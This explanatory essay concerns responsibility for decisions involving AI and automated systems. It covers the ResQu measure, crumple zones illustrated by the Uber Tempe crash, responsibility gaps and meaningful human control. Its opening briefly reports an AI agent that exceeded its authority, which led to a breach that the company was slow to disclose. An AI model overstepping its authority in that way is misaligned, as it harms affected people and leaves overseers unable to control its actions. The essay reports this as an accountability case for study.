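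OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach is easier to judge than the breach itself, because in August the company knew what had happened and was free to say so, whatever it could have foreseen in June. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not notify the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it wrote to an email address meant for public tip-offs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "our response here was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

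Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. In that case, only OpenAI, the company that would have to answer for the breach, was able to notice that the agent had exceeded its authority. The Australian government is considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one.

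## Causal responsibility: measuring how much of a decision is the human's

A caseworker can have full authority to set a score aside and still leave nearly every decision to the software. If he follows the score in 99 files out of 100, it seems fair to say the software mostly decides, but "mostly" is vague. The test of causation that Porter and colleagues recommend can't make it more precise, because the test doesn't rank causes. Douer and Meyer developed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to express the human's share of causal responsibility as a number from 0 to 1.

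This measure bases the caseworker's share of causal responsibility on how well an observer could predict his decisions from the software's output alone. His share is 0 if she could predict all of them, because he then adds nothing of his own, and 1 if the output doesn't help her predict them at all.

### Entropy and the human share

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H. For a choice X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

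H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. If the caseworker refuses half of all claims and the observer knows nothing else, each decision has an entropy of 1 bit, like the toss of a fair coin. If he refuses 90% of them, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because the observer will usually be right if she guesses a refusal. If he refuses every claim, the entropy is 0.

Now suppose the observer also sees Y, the software's classification of each claim. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the caseworker's decision that she has left, on average. The human share is the part of the original uncertainty that remains:

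Resp = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

An office can calculate this from its records, using

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two variables taken together. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, misprint the last term as H(X). That would give the uncertainty about the software's classification for someone who knows the caseworker's decision, which is a different quantity.

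Suppose the software flags half of all claims as likely fraud, and the caseworker follows it 90% of the time, equally often for flagged and unflagged claims. Then 45% of claims are flagged and refused, 45% are unflagged and approved, 5% are flagged and approved, and 5% are unflagged and refused. H(X,Y) is therefore 1.47 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit, a difference of 0.47 bits. H(X) is also 1 bit, because he refuses half of all claims, so dividing the difference by H(X) gives him a share of 47%.

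| How often he follows the software | His share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

A caseworker who disagrees with one recommendation in ten has nearly half the responsibility, for two reasons. First, a caseworker who ignored the software completely would still agree with it half the time by chance, so 50% agreement has to count as full independence. Second, at 90% agreement, the observer doesn't know which tenth of the decisions will go against the software, so she is a little unsure about every one.

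This formula covers a system that only classifies cases and leaves the final decision to a person. The general version replaces the person's choice with the final action that the person and the system take together, and replaces Y with everything the system contributed, including the information it collected and its analysis. It can therefore also cover systems that carry out some actions themselves.

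### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who decides whether to fire. They assumed that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the system is, and has his own information, independent of the system's. Under these assumptions, the operator's share of causal responsibility rises with his own sensitivity (his ability to tell targets from other objects) and falls as the system's sensitivity increases.

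In their numerical example, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as he is, and it is close to zero once the system is more than three times as sensitive. If the system is less than a third as sensitive as he is, he has almost all of the responsibility. When the two are equally sensitive, his share is 40–60% if both are accurate but 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor system gives even a poor operator little reason to change his mind.

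The model also gives the operator the same share of responsibility whether the weapon fires only after he approves or fires unless he stops it. He has the same information and final say in both cases, so in theory he should make the same decisions. The model ignores time pressure, a large omission. A caseworker who has until midnight to stop refusals may never get to some files, and those refusals go out without a decision from him.

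Douer and Meyer conclude that demanding a human "in the loop" can be futile, since a person can approve every action and still contribute very little. A low predicted share is what an operator should have if he makes good use of a system much better than he is, so it doesn't mean he is doing a bad job. An organisation that wants its staff to have a larger share may have to accept worse decisions.

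### Two experiments

To test whether people behave as the model predicts, Douer and Meyer had 60 students in Tel Aviv play quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether the item was intact or defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the two groups overlapped in length. A classification system also showed a red light for "defective" or a green light for "intact". Students gained one point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

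For half the students, the lengths overlapped a lot, which made these students weak inspectors (d′ = 1). For the rest, the lengths overlapped less (d′ = 2.3). Each student worked with both a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. They did 50 practice trials and 50 that counted with each system.

| Student | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
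|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Three of the predictions were fairly close, but weak students working with the strong system took far too large a share of the decision. The students and system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. The percentages make the difference in behaviour look larger than it is. If students went against red and green lights equally often, a share of 12% means going against the light in about one of the 50 counted trials, and 46% means about five.

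Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. That fits the students' behaviour, but the instructions may also have contributed to it. The students' stated mission was to rate and compare two systems the factory was thinking of buying, which gave them a reason to keep checking the lights against their own judgement.

In a second experiment, 30 other students, all weak inspectors, worked with two strong systems. One system gave the two kinds of error the same relative weight as the students' payoffs did. The other put so much weight on avoiding missed defects that it caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of the intact items. The model predicted a human share of 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%.

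The second system was just as good at telling defective items from intact ones, but it showed a red light in about 80% of trials, and only about half of those items were defective. The students therefore learned little from a red light and had to inspect the items themselves. A green light was right 99% of the time, but they trusted it far too little.

In the benefit office, too, whoever sets the threshold can change the caseworkers' share of responsibility without changing anyone's ability. If the office lowered the threshold from 80 to 40, the software would flag many more honest claims, and caseworkers would have to rely more on their own reading of the papers.

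Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and average measured shares was 0.98, so the model ranked the conditions well. But its predictions did not match the measured shares closely. They ranged from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares ranged only from 43% to 85%. The model was most wrong where the system was much better than the person and both valued the outcomes in the same way, which is the situation many organisations hope to create when they buy an AI system.

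### How responsible people felt

After working with each system, students rated statements about how much they had relied on it and how much it had contributed. In the first experiment, weak students rated their own contribution 2.5 out of 7 with the strong system and 4.3 with the weak one. Strong students rated theirs 3.9 with the strong system and 4.9 with the weak one. The four conditions fall in the same order by these ratings as by the measured shares, so people had a fairly good sense of how much they contributed.

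A statistical analysis suggested that the ratings depended mostly on how good the students thought the system was, and less on how much they had contributed. If so, praising a system to its operators might make them feel less responsible even if they work as before. The experiments didn't test this directly, since they never changed a system's reputation while keeping its performance the same.

Students also rated whether another person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". These ratings were nearly the same as the students' ratings of themselves once Douer and Meyer put both on a common scale. I wouldn't infer much from this, because the students rated different statements for themselves and for the other person.

 

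The self-ratings were about relying on the system, which is not the same as feeling answerable for a mistake.

### A factory alert and the people who judged it

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model outside the laboratory, to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button then, he ruins the milk.

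An alert that a container is empty is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that their own memory of whether a container was empty was right about 90% of the time. So even when an operator thinks the container still holds milk, an alert means there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Flushing a full container costs about 5,000 shekels, and a needless inspection costs 750 because it delays production for 15 minutes. When the operator suspects a false alert, flushing therefore costs about 11 shekels on average, while inspecting costs nearly 750. He should always follow the alert, so his ResQu share is zero.

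Douer and colleagues asked five people at the factory, each in a different job, to judge a hypothetical operator who obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought this colleague had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all held him fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator left the control room to check an alert that turned out to be correct. Most of the five approved, but three still held him responsible for the delay. This is the double bind again, since he could be held responsible whether he trusted the alert or checked it.

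Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but the four critics had a valid point that the calculation leaves out. The operator could have called the supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. The calculation allows only flushing or a 15-minute inspection, and a short call would have cost much less than either. The factory could also have displayed the time of the last filling next to each alert. A share of zero means that the operator added nothing to the alert if he followed the best policy available in the model. It doesn't measure whether the factory gave him good options.

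### Measuring a single event

The ResQu share is an average over many decisions, so it can't show how much the operator contributed to the loss of these 2,000 litres. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a measure for single events. It asks how many other things would have had to be different before a person's action made the difference to the outcome. If N is the smallest such number, the person's degree of responsibility is

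1 ÷ (N + 1)

If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Anyone whose action was not a cause has a degree of 0.

These degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole, because they add up to 6 in the close vote and almost 2 in the unanimous one. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they do not behave like probabilities, so a court could not use them directly to divide compensation.

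The two measures can give opposite results for the same event. The operator in the cheese factory has a ResQu share of 0, but his degree of responsibility for the ruined milk is 1, since the milk would have been fine if he had not pressed the button. Both values are correct, because the ResQu share describes a policy of always obeying the alert, while the degree of responsibility describes what happened that morning.

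Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The man with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The operator's degree of blame would be about 0.00025, the chance that an alert is false. It would be much higher if he knew, or should have known, that his supervisor had just filled the container.

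Douer and Meyer object that the counterfactual measure is deterministic and assesses one known set of past actions, which makes it unsuitable for designing systems. They later added their own measures for past events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), which begins with the case of UBS, a Swiss bank that lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right.

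When people have used a system many times, the average share is calculated from the records, as before. For a single decision, the method uses two numbers. One is the person's share in the information behind the decision. It is calculated by comparing three estimates of a probability, such as the probability of fraud: one based only on the system's warning, one based only on the person's own observations, and one that combines both correctly. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's own, the larger the person's share.

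The other number is how reasonable the action was:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) ÷ e^U(best action)

U is the value a person could expect from an action, given the information available at the time. The best action always scores 100%, even if it turns out badly.

Their numerical example can be read as a bank employee dismissing a fraud alert. The alert alone would make fraud 72% likely, while what the employee has seen herself would alone make it 1% likely. Combining the two correctly gives an 8% probability of fraud. Her share of the information is 79%, although the system is generally better at detecting fraud than she is. With the example's payoffs, dismissing the alert has an expected value of 7.6 and acting on it −8.4. She dismisses the alert, and the case turns out to be fraud. Her decision was still 100% reasonable, and a person who always decided this way in such cases would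 be wrong 8% of the time.

This is closer to a judgement of blame than the ResQu share, because it takes into account what the person knew. But scores between 0 and 100% depend on an arbitrary choice of units. In one of the paper's cases, the second-best action scores 78%. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would lower that score to 9% without changing which action is better. The result also depends on whose values go into the calculation. Refusing a doubtful claim may be the best action for a caseworker who wants to keep his bonus, but a terrible one if the calculation also includes the possible loss of the claimant's home.

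### What a high or low share means

The ResQu share measures how much a person causes a decision, even if they exercise no judgement. For example, a caseworker who decides every claim by tossing a coin has a share of 100%, because nobody could predict his decisions from the software's output.

At the other end, a caseworker who carefully examines every file and agrees with the software each time has a share of zero, the same as a colleague who accepts every recommendation without reading the file. The measure uses only the decisions people made, so it misses that the careful caseworker would have objected to a mistake. The office could tell the two apart by adding test files with known errors and seeing who catches them. A caseworker who always does the opposite of what the software recommends also has a share of zero, since his decisions are perfectly predictable from the recommendations.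 If a caseworker refuses every claim whatever the score, both entropies are zero and the share is undefined.

Two parties can also agree simply because both are right. Suppose half of all claims are fraudulent, and the caseworker decides each one before he looks at the software's score. He and the software are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 82% of claims, which gives him a ResQu share of 68%, although the software had no influence on him. If both are right 99% of the time, his share drops to 14%. The share therefore measures how much of his decision-making the software alone could not have supplied, not how much the software influenced him. That is useful to an office deciding whether it needs him, but it could seriously understate his part in the decisions he made.

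The result also depends on which records the office uses. If it looks only at claims the software flagged, the software's classification never varies, so a caseworker who overturns even a few of them gets a share of 100%. If it records only whether a score was above 80, a caseworker who privately refuses every claim above 85 will seem to be using his own judgement, even though the exact score determines all his decisions.

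Douer and Meyer list several limits of their work. The model assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time, so learning, fatigue or a software update can make an average misleading. They suggest recalculating the share at different times, or calculating it only over stable periods. The model also leaves out how long decisions take. Its predictions, though not its formula, assume a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable the system is. The experiments used students, mostly in engineering, who did a simple task and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

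### Using the numbers to judge blame

A low share of causal responsibility does not by itself excuse anyone, because the same share can have causes with very different implications for blame. The cheese-factory operator had a share of zero because the alert was far more reliable than his memory. A caseworker might also have a share of zero because he gets ninety seconds per file, because automation bias leads him to accept whatever the screen shows, or because he doesn't bother to read the file.

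A high share also does not show that somebody is at fault. The students with the oversensitive system were right to keep most of the decision for themselves. And if a caseworker's share is 8%, the formula cannot divide the remaining 92% among the people who built the software and chose the threshold.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to blaming people in proportion to their contribution, because this puts more blame on those who do more of the work. They consider systems that decide the clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a person. If the system makes an error that a person would have avoided, they hold the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on responsible. If the system passes the case on and the person gets it wrong, they hold the person responsible.

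This rule gives more weight to what each party should have done and points investigators towards the designer. But on the majority view that AI systems cannot be responsible, the designer would have to answer for the AI's part too. The rule is also too hard on the person, who may have made a reasonable decision on the information available. Other measures are still in development. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026), for example, bases its measure on how far some parties reduce the actions open to others.

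The ResQu share is most useful for checking claims about who decides. If an office says that a person decides every case, but the share calculated from its records is 2%, it has to explain what those people add. Douer and Meyer hope such figures will help protect operators from becoming "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they could hardly control.

Changes in the share can be more informative than its level. Suppose the caseworkers' share falls from 47% to 8% in the month the manager introduces a daily quota, while the software and the mix of claims stay the same. That would be good evidence that the quota moved decisions from the caseworkers to the software. To blame the manager for the wrong refusals that followed, an investigator would still have to show that she knew, or should have known, how unreliable the scores were.

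## Blame without control, and harm for which nobody answers

Suppose a quota has moved most decisions from the caseworkers to the software, and the office then disciplines a caseworker for refusing an honest claimant. He gets the blame for a decision he hardly controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology.

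The opposite failure is that nobody answers for the claimant's lost flat. The office might excuse the caseworker because the software in effect decided, the developer because it could not have predicted this refusal, and the manager because she never saw the claim.

### How operators come to absorb the blame

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

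Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports mentioned this much further down in their articles than the pilots' confusion.

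In discussing the crash, Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it gives that time and the handover still goes wrong, the autopilot has met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Certification can shift blame to the operator in this way without anybody intending it.

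Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than legal liability, and she chose cases that illustrate her idea. The operators in both cases made serious mistakes. She accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. So the complaint can only be that the operators got more than their share of the blame.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose accidents the press blamed on the computer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. She therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people form an opinion before they know the causes.

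### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The next day, a newspaper quoted the local police chief as saying that Uber was probably not at fault and that she did not rule out charges against the driver.

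The US transport safety board reconstructed the crash in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | has not yet detected anyone | looks down |
| 5.6 | detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | is looking down |
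| 1.2 | registers a collision course and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | is looking down |
| about 1 | is still suppressing braking | looks up |
| 0.2 | sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | hands over control | turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a collision, not just make it less severe.

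By a rough calculation, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and it needed about 21 metres to stop at the deceleration that police considered possible on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so without the delay the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than 39 miles per hour.

Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber switched off Volvo's system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. But Uber didn't fully replace the emergency braking function, and after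 the crash it made Volvo's braking available during tests.

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for more than 26 seconds. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show, based on her phone records. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said in court that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

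The company had made it harder for its drivers to stay attentive and less likely that their inattention would be caught. It had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It recorded its drivers on video but rarely checked the recordings. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, and in late 2017 she had received an award for her performance.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

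The criminal case was much narrower. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that with nobody else in the car, such a crash had only been a matter of time.

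This case fits only part of Elish's definition. Vasquez had the authority to take over at any moment, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. So the matching principle doesn't excuse her as it would excuse a driver who looked up in time but found that the brakes did not respond. The board also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and arguably nobody can watch an uneventful road for hours. That is a good excuse for a mind that wanders but a weaker one for watching a television show, if that is what she was doing, because she would have chosen to start it. If she was reading work messages, Uber would share the blame for the distraction itself.

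The case fits better with Elish's claim that blaming the operator protects others. Uber's managers had months to decide whether to keep a second employee in the car, and they had footage that would have shown them drivers looking at phones. They had more control than the operator except in the last six seconds, but she was the only person to face a criminal charge. The prosecutors may still have been right about the law, since they would have needed evidence of a crime by the company to charge it. Uber did face some consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family and the governor stopped its tests in Arizona.

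Blaming Vasquez was therefore reasonable, but Uber seems to have received too little of the blame. Reducing her sentence, as her lawyer asked, would not have corrected that.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments come closer than news coverage to showing whom people would blame if they all knew the same facts. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical cases in which a human driver and a machine driver shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made a mistake, people blamed the machine less.

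The result for single mistakes goes against the idea that people always blame the human. The result for double mistakes supports Elish and is more relevant to oversight, because an overseer fails when the system makes an error and she doesn't catch it, so nearly every oversight failure looks like a double mistake.

Research on mock jurors suggests that people also consider whether the machine was right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants sided against him more often if an AI system had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too. On this evidence, an operator who overrules a correct system is more likely to be held liable than one who makes the same error as the system. This doesn't quite fit the crumple-zone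 idea, because the operator who overruled the system had more influence on the outcome. But it gives operators a reason to follow the system when in doubt, which would make them less useful as overseers.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, compared people's judgements of humans and AI programs doing the same job. They used real cases from Florida in which a risk-scoring program had assessed defendants. In one experiment, 200 people read about early-career judges who followed bail advice from an AI program or from another judge hired as an adviser. In the other, 194 people read about bail decisions that an AI program or a human judge made alone. Each person saw eight cases, four with an AI program and four with a human, and rated statements about responsibility from −3 to 3.

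Participants gave the AI programs and the humans similar amounts of blame, liability and causal responsibility, but they gave the humans more role responsibility. They were more inclined to say that the task was a human's job, that the human had the authority and skills for it, and that the human should make sure it was done. In both experiments, participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the advice or decision, and they demanded this of AI programs nearly as much as of humans.

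Lima and colleagues never asked participants to rate the judge who had followed the advice, who would be the crumple zone. The participants' willingness to blame the software is therefore weaker evidence against crumple zones than it first appears. They also had no way to blame the developer or the court that had bought the program, so someone who thought the developer was at fault might have expressed this by blaming the program. The participants were also younger and more liberal than the American public.

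More worryingly, if most philosophers are right that software can't be a fitting target of blame, the participants directed some of their blame at something that can't answer for anything. In a real case, people who are satisfied with blaming the program may not look for anyone else to hold responsible.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He was writing about machines that continue to learn while people use them, and his argument can be set out in five steps:

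1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour sufficiently well.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules in response to experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control some of what it does.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for those actions.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So when such an action causes harm, nobody is responsible.

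Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Step 1 states the two familiar conditions, control and knowledge. Step 4 is the majority view about AI systems. Most of the dispute is about step 2 and whether "predict" means the same thing there as in step 1.

Suppose the benefit software learns from the caseworkers' decisions, and after a few months it starts to give high scores to people who apply in the last week of the month. Nobody at the developer could have predicted that particular pattern, but any of them could have predicted that software which learns from uncorrected refusals would pick up some unfair pattern. Blame usually requires only this more general foresight. For example, a builder who leaves a pit uncovered can be blamed for an injury without having known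 who would fall in.

In reply to the gap argument, Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm an autonomous weapon does if they knew or should have known it was unpredictable and still chose to deploy it. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. On this view, unpredictability can be a reason for blame, because it is one of the facts that should have made people hesitate.

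People also partly choose how unpredictable a system is. Miller points out that commanders could prevent a weapon from learning during a mission, limit its range and firepower, or use it only where there are no civilians. Many current AI models do not learn between updates. Their behaviour is hard to predict mainly because people give them open-ended tasks and nobody fully understands how they produce their outputs. So the literal version of step 2 applies to fewer systems than Matthias expected, although a broader version still holds.

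### What is left of the gap

The reply from foreseeable risk works well for careless deployment but less well for careful deployment. Suppose the developer tests its model thoroughly, the office trains its staff and checks a sample of refusals, and together they cut wrong refusals from 300 a year to 20. One of the 20 claimants still wrongly refused loses her flat. The developer and the office foresaw that some errors like this would happen, but they were right to use the software, so it's hard to blame them.

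Peter Königs argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022) that believers in responsibility gaps have not made clear when such gaps arise or why they would be bad. People accept that some harms are nobody's fault. If a careful driver hits a child who runs out from behind a van, most people call it an accident and don't look for a responsibility gap. A harm leaves a gap only if somebody should answer for it and no one does, and the argument from steps 1 to 5 doesn't show that anybody should.

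Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding people responsible takes several forms and that these practices are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Even if nobody is to blame for the decision to refuse the claimant, someone can still explain it to her, correct it and change the software.

This seems to be the right response to most cases of careful deployment. The claimant needs an explanation and her flat back, and she can get both without anyone being to blame for the error. But the response works only if somebody has a duty to explain and repair, and such duties do not arise by themselves. An office that treats the error as an accident and does nothing creates its own gap in responsibility, and it deserves blame for that.

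Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing else connected that person with the harm. Such an agreement is a good way to create a duty to explain, compensate or resign. It is less clear that it can create blame, since a general does nothing wrong just by signing a promise.

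The proposal also risks getting a signature from the person who finds it hardest to refuse. If the benefit office made its newest caseworker accept responsibility for the software's errors, it would fill the gap by making that caseworker a crumple zone. Under the matching principle, applied here before any harm occurs, the signature is fair only if the person who signs can also refuse to let the system run.

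John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some decisions are tragic because every option wrongs or harms somebody, as when two patients need the only free ventilator. People who make such choices may suffer for it, or deceive themselves that the choice was easy. If they pass the choice to someone else, that person suffers instead. If a machine could make the choice and nobody was responsible for it, people would be spared that burden.

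His argument depends on the choice being tragic. It doesn't apply to the honest claimant, because her case had a right answer and the office got it wrong. Even in the ventilator case, somebody has to decide whether the system should favour younger patients or those who arrived first. That person makes the tragic choice for hundreds of patients at once, although probably with less distress than a doctor at the bedside. The family of the patient who dies might also want someone to tell them why, and they did not agree to give up that explanation for the doctor's peace of mind.

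Organisations have their own reasons to claim that nobody is responsible. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the case of Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved passengers. The airline had put the chatbot on its own website, but argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars.

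### Many hands

Some apparent gaps have a much older explanation. In 1980, Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, with the Therac-25 as one of her examples.

The problem of many hands differs from Matthias's gap in that a complete record would often solve it. In the benefit office, an investigator who doesn't know about the developer's warning letter might think nobody could have foreseen the wrong refusals. Once she finds the letter in the manager's drawer, she knows whom to blame. If Matthias is right, even a complete record of his cases would only confirm that no one could have predicted or controlled the outcome.

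The two problems can overlap. Imagine that no letter exists. The developer gives house moves slightly too much weight, the office sets the threshold slightly too low and the quota is slightly too high. Each choice is reasonable given what the person who made it knew, but together they cause the claimant to lose her flat. A complete record shows many small contributions and no serious fault. A paper form with a points system could have produced the same result, but AI adds to the problem by bringing more contributors into each decision, including people who collected data years earlier for another purpose.

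Finding out which problem one has matters because the remedies differ. Better records and clearly assigned duties help with the problem of many hands. If a system really is beyond anyone's control, the only remedies are to restrict it or to decide in advance who will answer for it.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed the best-known remedy for responsibility gaps. Calvert describes their two conditions, tracking and tracing, in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025).

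Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons call for something different. A person need not steer it from moment to moment. The builders of Uber's car wanted it to avoid pedestrians, but it failed this test because its software responded properly to that reason only if the pedestrian used a crosswalk.

Tracing requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who helps design or operate it, understands what it can do, and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. That person need not be the operator. For software that refuses claims overnight, it might be an official who approved its use and knows how often it is wrong.

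These conditions improve on requiring only a person in the loop. A caseworker who accepts every score in ninety seconds is in the loop, but the software doesn't respond to his reasons and he doesn't understand it. The conditions also let people control a system without supervising each case, which is useful when the system acts faster than they can.

An objection to tracking is that people have conflicting reasons. The manager wants to save money, the claimant wants a fair hearing, and the public wants both less fraud and less hardship. Software that refuses every doubtful claim responds well to the manager's reasons, so one can say that it lacks meaningful human control only after deciding that her reasons are not the relevant ones. Calvert describes a proposal to arrange reasons on a scale, from the distant values of a society to the immediate intentions of a driver. This helps designers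 list whose reasons are involved, but it doesn't tell them whose should prevail. The tracking condition works best where that is already obvious, as it is when a car is about to hit someone.

Miller argues that machines cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence and can respond only to stand-ins for them, such as the colour of a uniform. If so, a system can track the stand-in perfectly and still fail to track the reason. The benefit software has this defect because it treats house moves as a stand-in for dishonesty. Designers can reply that tracking doesn't require understanding, only the right behaviour in the situations that matter. They would then have to test those situations, including ones where the stand-in is present but the reason is not, or the reverse.

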